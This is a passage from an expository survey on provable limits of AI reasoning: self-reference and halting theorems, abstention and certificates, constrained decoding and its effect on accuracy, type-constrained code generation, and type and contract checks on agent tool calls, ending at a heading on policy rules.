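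For any calibrated system that always finishes, they write a program that runs the system on the program's own text many times. It compares the results with tosses of a fair coin until it can tell, with 99% confidence, whether the answer "halts" comes up more or less than half the time. If more, the program runs forever, and if less, it stops. So a system that answers "halts" on most runs is judging a program that almost never halts, and one that gives this answer on a minority of runs is judging a program that almost always does. Both estimates are off by far more than 0.25. At exactly half, the comparison usually never ends, so the program rarely halts and the estimate is again too far off. The system can stay calibrated only by never answering "halts", and in that case the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99. (The paper concludes that the system must always abstain, which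 is slightly too strong. By its definition, the system could still answer "does not halt" on up to about a quarter of its runs.)

This standard is much stricter than ordinary calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, and she can be wrong about any particular day. Panigrahy and Sharan apply their test to each program separately. A program without randomness either halts or doesn't, so a system that answers "halts" on 60% of its runs fails the test even if the program halts. The theorem therefore doesn't limit forecasts that are calibrated on average.

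### What the theorem costs a system

The result depends largely on the definition of human-level reasoning. A system that solved every famous open problem in mathematics and declined only on G would not meet the definition, although declining on G alone would hardly reduce its general capability. An infallible mathematician whose colleagues trust her would also fail to meet it if a program could consult her before deciding whether to stop.

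Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They reply that Gödel's and Turing's theorems were also about worst cases and still showed the limits of mathematics and computation. They also speculate that programs which call the AI system judging them may not be far-fetched once systems are general-purpose. Programs that call language models are now common, but whether G halts must also depend on A's verdict about G itself. An engineer who finds such a program can remove the call or accept "don't know" as A's answer.

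The human's advantage also comes from an assumption rather than from better reasoning. The argument itself proves only that if A is accurate, then G always halts, and A could prove that too. People who trust A add its accuracy as an axiom and conclude that G always halts. If A did the same and answered "always halts", it would make the answer false. A second AI system that trusted A could answer correctly, because G doesn't consult it. The theorem thus separates A from outsiders who trust it, whether they are humans or machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior, unlike the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that people can see truths that no machine can prove.

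An accurate A has to abstain on G whether or not anyone trusts it, so trust doesn't make A less capable. When people begin to trust A, they gain a proof about G, and A then falls short of the human level even though it hasn't changed.

Provable guarantees have one real drawback. A system that people have proved accurate can never report everything that follows from the axioms they used. Suppose engineers prove from the standard axioms of set theory that A is accurate. Together with the conditional that G always halts if A is accurate, this gives a proof from the same axioms that G always halts, which A will never report. This supports a weak form of the claim that provability limits intelligence. But the theorem shows only that such a system misses G and programs like it, which is no reason to think it also misses useful questions.

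Engineers could try to avoid the problem by training a new version, A′, to give the right answer about G. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that this "only pushes the problem one step further", because someone can then write a new G about A′. Logicians have known a similar pattern since the 1930s. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recounts that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Turing studied the series of stronger systems produced by repeatedly adding the current system's consistency as a new axiom. Adding each axiom is mechanical, but no mechanical test can always determine which ways of continuing the series are valid.

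The reply shows that no version is final, but it doesn't rule out further progress. Every accurate system must decline some question, but for any given question, some accurate system can answer it. If a program always halts, for example, some accurate system answers that it does, even if only because its designers stored that answer.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

Self-reference can also make a system fail on problems much simpler than judging arbitrary programs. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, study systems that must answer a question correctly however it is phrased. They call this consistent reasoning and regard it as essential to human intelligence. For example, someone told that Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm tall will say that Lisa is taller, whatever the wording.

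In the main example, Jen needs a total chemotherapy dose of 1 in the shortest possible time. She can receive two treatments, each of which delivers its drug at its own rate. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should receive only the faster treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose between the treatments takes the same time, so there are many correct answers.

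The difficulty arises because a question's phrasing may give a rate either as a fraction or as a computer program that calculates it to any required precision. Two such programs may agree to a million decimal places and still differ later, so no general method can tell whether the rates are equal.

Bastounis and colleagues divide the paradox into five parts. The first is that if each problem comes in only one phrasing, a system exists that always answers correctly, which they call SpecialBot. This is possible because their collection contains only one problem with more than one correct answer. A designer can store an answer to the single sentence that describes this tie, and for every other sentence the system can calculate both rates until they differ.

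The second part is that a system which always answers, and accepts every phrasing, will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. In a simplified version of the construction, one treatment's rate is exactly 1/2, and a program supplies the other's. The program contains the AI system's own code and runs it on this same question. While the system is working, the program gives the rate as 1/2 to any requested precision. Once the system answers, the program settles on a rate very slightly above or below 1/2, whichever makes the answer wrong. The question needs to be only a little longer than the system's code, by at most 3,300 characters if the program is written in MATLAB.

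In this simplified version, the wrong answer does Jen almost no harm, because the two rates are so close that the treatment times may differ by less than a millionth of a second. The construction depends on requiring the system to find the exact optimum, which few doctors would demand. A system that only had to come within a millionth of a second of the shortest time could avoid this failure.

The third part is about detecting errors. Even someone who knows one correct answer cannot always determine whether a different answer is also correct, because that depends on whether the rates are equal. Randomness does not help, because no randomised checker can be right more than half the time on every question. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an artificial general intelligence "cannot be 'almost sure'". But the theorem limits a checker's accuracy only on its worst question, so a checker subject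 to this limit could still be right on 99.9% of the questions that people ask. The fourth part is that a system may give a correct answer that no system can prove correct.

The last part shows that a system can accept every phrasing and never be wrong, provided it can say "I don't know". The user gives it a question and a time limit in minutes. In the chemotherapy example, the system can calculate both rates until they differ or the time runs out. If they differ, it replies "I know" with the correct answer and a proof. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem that has a single correct answer, but when the two rates are equal it always replies "I don't know".

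The system needs a time limit because, if the rates haven't differed yet, it cannot tell whether they are equal or whether more calculation would show a difference. No program can determine in advance which questions it will eventually solve, so a system that is never wrong has to try for a while and then give up, as people do.

The paradox therefore rules out systems that are always right and always answer, but a system can always be right if it sometimes abstains. Bastounis and colleagues explain how to add such a system to a general chatbot. When a prompt indicates that the question belongs to the chemotherapy collection, the chatbot passes it to the specialised system. The chatbot keeps all its abilities and is now never wrong on that collection. Designers can repeat this for other kinds of problem.

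### When a system should abstain

Most AI systems that abstain do so for statistical reasons, such as the model's confidence falling below a threshold. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that such methods achieve what their theorem requires. A threshold can make errors rarer, but the model can still be wrong when its confidence is high. To guarantee no errors, a system must answer only when it has established the answer, for instance with a proof that a separate program can check.

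Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a similar rule for chatbots that answer questions of public importance, such as whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The chatbot may answer yes or no only if it can present a certificate, meaning grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". Jülich shows that a system that certified a verdict in every case would amount to a decision procedure for the question. Where no such procedure exists, designers cannot remove "Undetermined" without giving up the certificates or excluding the hard cases.

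A certificate for a claim like this also depends on standards that people have chosen. In Jülich's example, a citizen can accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms and still ask why the threshold for serious corruption is $500,000. The certificate can show that the chatbot applied the threshold correctly, but the institutions that chose the threshold have to defend it.

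### Certainty and scope

A system that faces a wide range of questions can keep a guarantee by abstaining. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes a general limit on systems that have to get every answer right. He represents an AI system M as a function *f* from a set of possible inputs *I* to a set of possible outputs *O*, and defines two quantities.

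- *Certainty* is C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ Spec(*x*)], where Spec(*x*) is the correct answer to input *x*. The second term is the system's highest probability of error on any input.
- *Scope* is S(M) = K(*I*) + K(*O*), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object.

The conjecture is that a system's certainty C(M) multiplied by its scope S(M) is at most *k* for every "sufficiently expressive" system, where *k* is a single constant between 0 and 1. A perfectly certain system could then have a scope of at most *k*. Floridi contrasts a calculator for single-digit sums, which has high certainty and small scope, with GPT-4, which has large scope and makes mistakes.

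The names "certainty" and "scope" are slightly misleading. Certainty depends only on the worst input, so a system that always gets one question wrong and a trillion others right has a certainty of zero. "Don't know" also counts as an error unless the specification lists it as a correct answer. Scope measures how hard a set is to describe, not how much it contains. The set of all texts of up to a million characters includes almost anything a person might type, but a very short program can list it. A list of a few thousand random passwords contains far less but has a much higher Kolmogorov complexity.

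Floridi corrected the formula once, and *No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) disproves the corrected version. Floridi doesn't specify which of the two standard kinds of Kolmogorov complexity he means, so Immediato disproves the formula for each.

With prefix complexity, no valid program may be the beginning of another. The empty program is the beginning of every program, so it cannot be valid, and every valid program is at least one bit long. The input set and the output set therefore each have a complexity of at least 1, and scope is at least 2. But if certainty is at least 1/2, the conjecture requires scope to be at most 2*k*, which is less than 2. Every system that is right at least half the time on its worst input therefore violates the inequality, including Floridi's calculator, which has a certainty of 1 and would need a scope below 1.

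With plain complexity, one program can be the beginning of another, so the two-bit minimum no longer holds. Immediato instead uses the fact that only finitely many objects have a complexity below any given bound, so he can choose a finite output set as complex as he likes. He then picks any rule that assigns a correct output to each of finitely many inputs, and a system, such as a lookup table, that follows the rule exactly. The system's certainty is 1 and its scope can be made larger than any limit, so their product can exceed *k*.

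Floridi could answer that a lookup table isn't "sufficiently expressive", a term he leaves undefined. Immediato replies that excluding all systems with finite inputs and outputs would also exclude the examples that motivated the conjecture. A narrower definition might exclude lookup tables and keep those examples, but Floridi would have to state it, and the inequality would still fail for the calculator.

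The disproof applies only to the published inequality. *Epistemic Trade-Off* (Immediato, 2025), an earlier critique, called the underlying idea "a compelling intuition" and objected mainly that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so engineers could not apply the formula. Floridi claims informally that no system can guarantee a flawless answer to every possible input if those inputs include the full variety of photographs, prose and video. Immediato's argument does not contradict this claim, because a lookup table needs a correct answer for every input in advance.

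There is also a good reason to believe the informal claim. As Floridi notes, rich inputs often leave several interpretations open. If a photograph of a road sign is so blurred that the number could be 30 or 80, neither a person nor any system, however intelligent, can tell which it is, because the camera didn't record the digit. The system can abstain, or its designers can guarantee something weaker, such as that the answer is always a valid speed limit. Making the system less intelligent would not help, because the obstacle is missing information or, in other cases, the lack of a precise definition of a correct answer.

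Floridi himself recommends hybrid designs in which generative models handle messy inputs and a small verified core handles critical tasks. He contrasts Coq, a proof checker that offers certainty in a narrow formal language, with AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs for a wide range of problems without guaranteeing that they are correct. But engineers can combine the two approaches through proof-carrying code. A model writes the program and its proof, and Coq checks the proof.

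## Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding applies the rule while the model is writing, so the model never produces an invalid output, whereas proof-carrying code checks a program after the model has finished it. OpenAI uses constrained decoding for its calendar entries. *Structured Outputs Deep-dive*, a post on the company's developer forum, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it converts the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text.

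### How masking works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the software draws a special token that ends the output. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a common variant called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token.

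Constrained decoding adds a few steps to this loop:

1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema or grammar into an automaton, whose state records how far the output has progressed through the rule.
2. At each step, the software uses the automaton to find the allowed tokens. A token is allowed if at least one valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
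4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It draws a token, moves the automaton to its next state and returns to step 2. The end token is allowed only when the text is a complete valid output.

Suppose a field must contain a day of the week, and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6, "Friday" 0.3 and "Thursday" 0.1. The mask removes "the", which leaves a total of 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives "Friday" a probability of 0.75 and "Thursday" 0.25.

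A rule about a flat list of fields needs only a fixed number of states. Nested structures, such as brackets inside brackets, also need a record of which brackets are still open. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an existing grammar parser to find the allowed tokens. The method needs no retraining and works with any model that generates text token by token, if the software can read the model's token probabilities.

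The main engineering difficulty is that a model's tokens don't match the grammar's symbols. A single token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field, so the software has to work out in advance which tokens the grammar allows in each state. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that earlier methods needed tens of minutes to prepare a common grammar, and presents an algorithm that does it about 18 times faster. It also reports that other tools "often crash or produce incorrect outputs". As with any checker, the guarantee depends on the software working as designed.

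### What the mask guarantees

At least one valid output is possible at the start, and every allowed token keeps at least one possible, so the model can always complete a valid output. It can stop only at the end of a valid output, so every finished output obeys the rule, whatever probabilities the model calculates.

Masked outputs can still be invalid if they are cut off at the length limit. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that 92.2% of outputs in its tests were valid with masking, compared with 55.7% when the prompt only requested the format. Length limits and software faults could both explain the 7.8% that were invalid with masking.

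As with any calendar entry that fits its schema, a valid output can still name the wrong day.

### What happens to the right answer

A short calculation shows that masking can never make a valid answer less probable, even though it interferes with every choice the model makes.

Call the total probability of the allowed tokens at a given step the allowed mass, *Z*. Masking changes an allowed token's probability from *p* to *p*/*Z*. Multiplying these together for an output Y with *T* tokens gives

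P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where P(Y) is the probability of Y without the mask, and the *Z*s are the allowed masses at each step along Y's own path. Each *Z* is at most 1, because it is a sum of probabilities, and dividing by numbers no greater than 1 cannot make P(Y) smaller.

If the right answer obeys the rule, masking never lowers its probability. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Constrained Decoding* and add that the probability rises whenever the mask removes a token that the model might have chosen along the answer's path. Similarly, the mask doesn't change the output of greedy decoding if the unmasked output is already valid, because the most probable token at every step is allowed.

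The result holds for a fixed prompt, and only if answers that break the rule are counted as wrong. Suppose the schema requires JSON, a standard data format with braces and named fields, and a model without a mask correctly replies "The answer is 14." The mask forbids that reply, and the model may then write a different number inside the braces. A lenient examiner who ignored the format would say that masking had replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but a program that can only read JSON could not have used the original reply.

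### Masking and discarding

Another way to enforce the rule is to let the model write freely, discard any invalid output and try again. This divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, the total probability of all valid outputs, so their relative odds stay the same. Masking instead divides an output's probability, at each step, by the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step. These totals differ from one output to another, so the relative odds change.

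An example shows how much constrained decoding can change a model's output. The model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and the right answer starts with B. The rule allows both tokens. After A, it allows only one token, which the model gives a probability of 0.01. After B, the allowed token has a probability of 1.

| Output | Writing freely | Masking | Discarding |
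|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with B, valid and right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.917 |
| Starts with A, valid but wrong | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| Starts with A, invalid | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |

With masking, the software draws A nine times out of ten, because the constraint still allows A at that point, and must then take the one allowed token, however improbable. The right answer keeps its probability of 0.1, as the formula requires, but every output that would have been invalid is now valid and wrong. With discarding, the total probability of a valid output is 0.109, so the probability of the right answer among the outputs that are kept is 0.1 divided by 0.109, or about 0.92.

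Discarding invalid outputs and retrying takes about nine attempts on average in this example. If the system stopped after one attempt, it would be right 10% of the time, wrong 0.9% of the time, and would give no answer otherwise. Masking is also right 10% of the time, but it is wrong the other 90%. Guaranteeing valid output can therefore remove a useful warning, because a malformed output is sometimes a sign that the model was heading toward a wrong answer.

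In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and once it had written a 0, the mask forced it to write four more zeros.

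*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same case for a model that assigns every string equal probability. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but with masking it appears half the time.

To match the odds from discarding while writing token by token, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would end with a valid output if it wrote freely from there. In the example with A and B, this chance is 0.01 after A and 1 after B, so the weights are 0.009 and 0.1, which give the same odds as discarding. For a real model, calculating the chance exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible continuations. Discarding avoids this calculation but can take impractically many attempts when the rule is strict and the output is long.

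Park and colleagues start with ordinary masking and adjust the odds after each sample. Once the model has produced 00000, the software can calculate how little of the probability after an initial 0 belongs to valid outputs, and it reduces the weight of that choice for the next sample. They proved that the odds approach the correct ones as samples accumulate, although on some tasks the odds had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

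Correcting the odds did not consistently produce better answers. Park and colleagues tested the method on small programming problems with Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. On one problem, 1,588 of the 2,000 corrected samples were right, compared with 12 from ordinary masking. On another, the corrected method found the right answer 69 times and ordinary masking found it 363 times. Both results are possible under the formula. If the right answer in the example had started with A, masking would have raised its probability from 0.009 to 0.9, while discarding would have raised it only to 0.083. Discarding preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, which helps only if those probabilities favor right answers.

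Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the same formula and use it to measure distortion. They call the allowed mass "feasible mass" and define the "projection tax" at each step as log(1/*Z*). The tax is zero if the model was certain to obey the rule anyway. With natural logarithms, the tax in the example is about 4.6 on the path through A and zero on the path through B. The total tax on an output, averaged over the outputs that masking produces, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

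Much of the distortion that masking causes in real outputs comes from punctuation. A model that would normally begin with "Okay" or "The" gives an opening brace very little probability, so a mask that requires the brace makes the model write something unlike its normal output. Reddy and colleagues therefore let the model write an unconstrained draft first, then apply the mask while it writes a second output with the draft in its context. This makes the braces more probable because the model only has to reformat an answer it has already found. On GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems, this method raised accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion.

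### Room to reason

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with the equation 3(2*x* − 1) = 81. The right answer is 14, but under a schema with a single field for the final answer, their model wrote 27. Distorted odds may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that the model completed the first step, dividing 81 by 3 to get 27, and the schema left it nowhere to write the next.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that a grammar with no room for intermediate reasoning can limit what a model is able to compute. A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers in sequence, however long the question is. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer after one such pass.

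In a single pass, a model of this kind can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, which covers circuits of fixed depth. Deciding whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Larger maps can require routes with more turns. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no such model can answer the question correctly in a single pass for maps of every size.

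A model that can write down its working avoids this limit, because it can list the junctions it has reached, read the list back and extend it. Banerjee and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that, for any Turing machine whose number of steps grows only polynomially with the input, some language model can carry out those steps by writing about one token per step.

The remedy is to change the grammar so that it allows working before the answer. If G is the original grammar, the new one accepts any text of the form R followed by G, where R is the working. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this restores the model's lost computing power. The final answer still has to obey G, so the guarantee on it is as strong as before. The loss came from leaving no room for working, not from the guarantee itself, since an unmasked model that answered in one word would face the same limit.

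Their system, CRANE, lets the model reason freely and applies the mask only to the parts that another program will read. In one example, the model had to write a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle. With the mask on throughout, its formula was valid but wrong. Without a mask, it reasoned first but wrote a formula with a syntax error. With CRANE, the formula was both valid and correct. On tests of symbolic mathematics and logic, CRANE was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than both ordinary masking and free generation.

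Letting a model reason freely before it answers may not prevent all of the accuracy loss from constrained decoding. Reddy and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, applying the mask only to its answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 63.2% to 51.2%. When a second model rewrote the unconstrained answer under the mask, accuracy was 62.6%.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

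In the 2024 paper *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues found that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to reason inside a structured format such as JSON than in ordinary prose. The paper brought prominence to the worry that format rules damage reasoning. Later researchers mostly accept the finding but disagree about whether the loss comes from the mask or from asking for the format at all.

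To separate the two, Lee and colleagues gave each model the same questions with no format request, with a prompt that requested a format, and with that prompt plus a mask. They tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, using four formats including JSON. They ignored format when grading the answers.

Average accuracy was 61.5% with no required format, 57.3% when the prompt requested one, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so the request caused most of the loss. Of 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those showed it even without the mask.

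Part of the reason seems to be that models write less when they have to follow a format. Lee and colleagues found that the formatted output was shorter than the free one in 71% of the pairs they compared. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformatting the answer in a second step raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average. Reddy and colleagues and CRANE arrived at the same remedy from the theory of masking, and it works whichever explanation is correct.

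Reddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MATH-500 and reached the opposite conclusion. Their 14-billion-parameter model solved 76.0% of the problems with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the JSON schema, and 47.6% with the mask. The other five models followed the same pattern, losing 10.6 to 30.6 points between the plain prompt and the mask. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the mask is the main cause of the losses, which occurred even though the schema had a field for the steps of the solution.

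Most of this loss depends on how one scores the unmasked outputs. The 70.8% figure includes right answers in outputs that broke the schema. Reddy and colleagues also score prompting by a stricter standard, under which an output must be both right and valid. By that standard, the same model gets 47.0%, almost exactly what it gets with the mask. For all six models, the strict scores on MATH-500 with and without the mask differ by at most 3.4 points. The mask therefore destroyed few answers that a program could have used. But it also failed to turn right answers in malformed outputs into right answers in valid ones, and someone who only needs the format for convenience would reasonably count that as a loss.

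Even in Lee and colleagues' data, the mask itself seems to lower scores somewhat. For JSON on MATH-500, requesting the format lowered their open-weight models' scores by about 7 points on average, and adding the mask brought the loss to about 11. The larger losses in Reddy and colleagues' experiment may also reflect older models and stricter marking. Lee and colleagues found that automatic marking missed many right answers written in unexpected notation, and using a language model to mark answers instead reduced the average loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

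Even by the strict standard, masking sometimes scored lower than prompting. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% with prompting and 86.4% with masking. The formula allows this only by chance if the prompts are the same and the mask allows everything the examiner accepts, so one of those conditions probably failed. In the same paper's test of symbolic mathematics, for instance, the unmasked prompt specifies START and END labels around the model's formula, while the grammar for the masked runs requires double angle brackets.

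Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove such mismatches by comparing masked and unmasked generation with the same prompt and the same required format. They tested eleven open-weight models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and counted any output that broke the format as wrong. Under these conditions, accuracy with masking was almost always equal to or higher than accuracy without it.

Some of the gains are much less impressive than they look. Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K, but only because Nguyen and colleagues counted almost none of its unmasked outputs as valid JSON. They rejected, for example, correct JSON wrapped in code-block markers. The results are more informative where models reasoned in prose and only the final answer had to be JSON, because nearly all the unmasked answers were valid. There, eight of the nine models tested on GSM8K gained between 2 and 7 points. The ninth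 gained 28, but more than a third of its unmasked answers were invalid.

Many of these gains came from rules about the content of the answer. In one task, the model must join the last letters of four names. Llama3-8B scored 53.6% with a mask that enforced only the JSON format, and 71.0% with a mask that also required exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". With the stricter mask, it answered "oyaa". The hard guarantee made the system more capable here because the rule contained true information about the answer that the model had failed to use.

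A rule that forbids the natural answer lowers accuracy instead. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but used a mask that allowed only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The models could still express most, but not all, of their judgments in other words.

The loss of accuracy may also depend on training. Two of the commercial models in Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, were slightly more accurate with a JSON mask than with no format. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with JSON, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points under a mask for XML, another data format. Its output was valid, but it skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it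 for JSON only, since the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask.

*GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a particular grammar without example answers. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved greedy decoding under the mask by 9.8 points on average without increasing the compute needed for generation. Both results suggest that much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity with the format, which developers can reduce while keeping the guarantee.

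### Code that passes a type checker

A grammar can guarantee that a program is well formed, but many programs that obey the grammar still fail to compile. In the programming language TypeScript, every value has a type, such as number or string (text). If `age` is a number, `age.toUpperCase()` is grammatical, but the compiler rejects it because numbers can't be converted to upper case. Whether the expression is valid depends on how `age` was declared, possibly hundreds of lines earlier, and an ordinary grammar doesn't track declarations.

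Niels Mündler, Jingxuan He and colleagues extended masking to type errors in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). Their automaton tracks the types of the variables declared so far and allows a token only if the program can still be completed without a type error.

The hard part is deciding whether the model can still complete an unfinished expression correctly. Suppose a function has to return a number, and the model has written `return name`, where `name` is a string. Stopping there would return the wrong type, but the model could continue with `.length`, which gives the number of characters in the string. A mask that rejected `name` would rule out this correct program. The software therefore searches through the operations available on a string, and on the results of those operations, and allows the token if any sequence of them leads to a number.

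Mündler and colleagues tested the method on writing programs, translating them from another language and repairing broken ones, using models of various sizes, the largest with more than 30 billion parameters. The method cut compilation errors by more than half, and more of the programs worked correctly. The increase in correct programs fits the formula, because a correct program has to compile. Removing tokens that can only lead to type errors therefore cannot lower a correct program's probability, provided that the software accepts every program the compiler would accept.

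That condition is harder to meet for a programming language than for a calendar schema. A checker that covers only part of TypeScript blocks correct programs that use the rest. And a program with no type errors may still do the wrong thing. For example, a call that deletes the only backup can have the same types as one that deletes a temporary file, so an agent that can make such calls also needs rules about which files it may delete.

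## Type-checked tool calls and permission rules for agents

An AI agent acts by making tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments. The program around the model then runs the tool and returns the result before the model writes its next call. A call has no effect until the program runs it, so the program can check each call first and refuse to run it.

Suppose Alice, whose manager is Carol, tells her assistant, "Email the report to my manager." The assistant can search Alice's files, look people up in the company directory and call `send_email`, which takes a recipient, a subject, a body and an attachment. Before the email goes out, a program can check whether these arguments have the right types, whether the conditions for running the tool are met, whether the call follows the company's written policy and where each value came from. These checks catch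 different mistakes, and some have much greater drawbacks than others.

### Argument types

The simplest check compares the call with the tool's signature, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and the type of each. For an email tool, the recipient must be an email address and the attachment must be a file. Masking can enforce this while the model writes, just as it does for a calendar entry. This prevents a call with no recipient, but not one that mistakenly sends last year's report to Bob.

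A check of this kind may not make an agent more successful. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write short programs combining several tools and may run each program only once. Averaged over seven models, 62% of the programs succeeded as first written. The success rate rose to 86% when a language model checked each draft against a list of requirements for that task and sent faulty drafts back for repair. When ordinary software did the checking instead, by comparing each call with its signature, the agents did worse than with no checking.

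Most of the serious mistakes didn't violate a signature. A program might pass one tool's output to the wrong place or invent a value, and still finish without an error. This explains why the signature checker found so little to repair, but not why it made the results worse.

The 86% comes with no guarantee, because a language model made the judgments. The method also depends on accurate documentation. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the argument names in the documentation with wrong ones, GPT-4o succeeded 42% of the time with the method and 60% without it, because the repairs changed correct calls to match the wrong names. A sound checker built from the same documentation would do no better, since it would reject the correct calls every time.

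### Declining to call a tool

Sometimes an assistant should make no tool call, for instance when Alice asks a legal question and the assistant has only a weather tool. A mask that allows only tool names makes this impossible. Even if the mask includes "None" as an option, the model can become worse at declining.

In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested this on three small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. Each question came with ten tools, and the mask allowed only the tools' names and "None". On 200 questions for which no tool was suitable, the mask lowered accuracy by more than chance would explain in four of the six combinations of model and language, and raised it by that much in none. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 35.5%. On another 200 questions that needed a tool, the mask raised accuracy in every combination. Across both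 kinds of question, it raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, mostly because the largest model became much better at choosing tools.

This is consistent with the result that masking never makes a valid right answer less probable, because Lee's scoring also accepts longer answers that contain "None", which the mask forbids. A model that would have started with "The" has to start with "None" or a tool's name instead, and it may pick a tool. An exploratory analysis in the same paper fits this explanation. The loss rose steeply with the probability the model had assigned to forbidden first tokens once that probability passed about 0.48, but was unrelated to it below that point.

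A mask can also suppress tool calls altogether. Lee cites an experiment by Fangzheng Li and colleagues in which a JSON schema forbade the bracket that opens a tool call in one family of models. The open-weight models they tested called tools every time without the schema and never with it. Neither result shows that large current models have the same problem. In both cases, the rules left out a form of output that the model needed, and a designer can add that form to the rules.

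### Conditions before and after a call

A type check doesn't restrict when a tool may run. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds this restriction with contracts, written in a notation that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about programs. The contract {P} t {Q} means that the precondition P must hold before tool t runs, and the tool's result must satisfy the postcondition Q.

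The system keeps a trusted state, a table of facts that each have a name, a value and a type. A call then goes through these steps:

1. The software finds tools that may suit the current step and assigns each a probability.
2. It sets the probability of every tool whose precondition fails to zero and rescales the rest, as a mask does with tokens.
3. It draws a tool from those that remain and runs it.
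4. It tests the result against the postcondition. If the result passes, the software adds it to the trusted state. Otherwise it discards the result and leaves the state unchanged.

For Alice's request, the precondition of `send_email` might be that the trusted state contains an address for her manager, Carol, and a file for the report. If the model has guessed Carol's address, the state has no entry for it, and the assistant can't use the tool until it looks the address up. For this check to work, every fact in the trusted state must come from a call that met its contract. The postcondition is weaker protection because the software tests it after the tool has run, and discarding the result doesn't unsend an email.

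These conditions don't have to lower performance. On ToolBench, a set of tasks involving more than 16,000 programming interfaces, GPT-5.2 with ToolGate passed 85.5%, 93.0% and 91.8% of the tasks in three groups. The best of five other methods passed 82.8%, 90.5% and 88.5%. But ToolGate also has its own way of searching for tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from the contracts.

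### Rules compiled from a written policy

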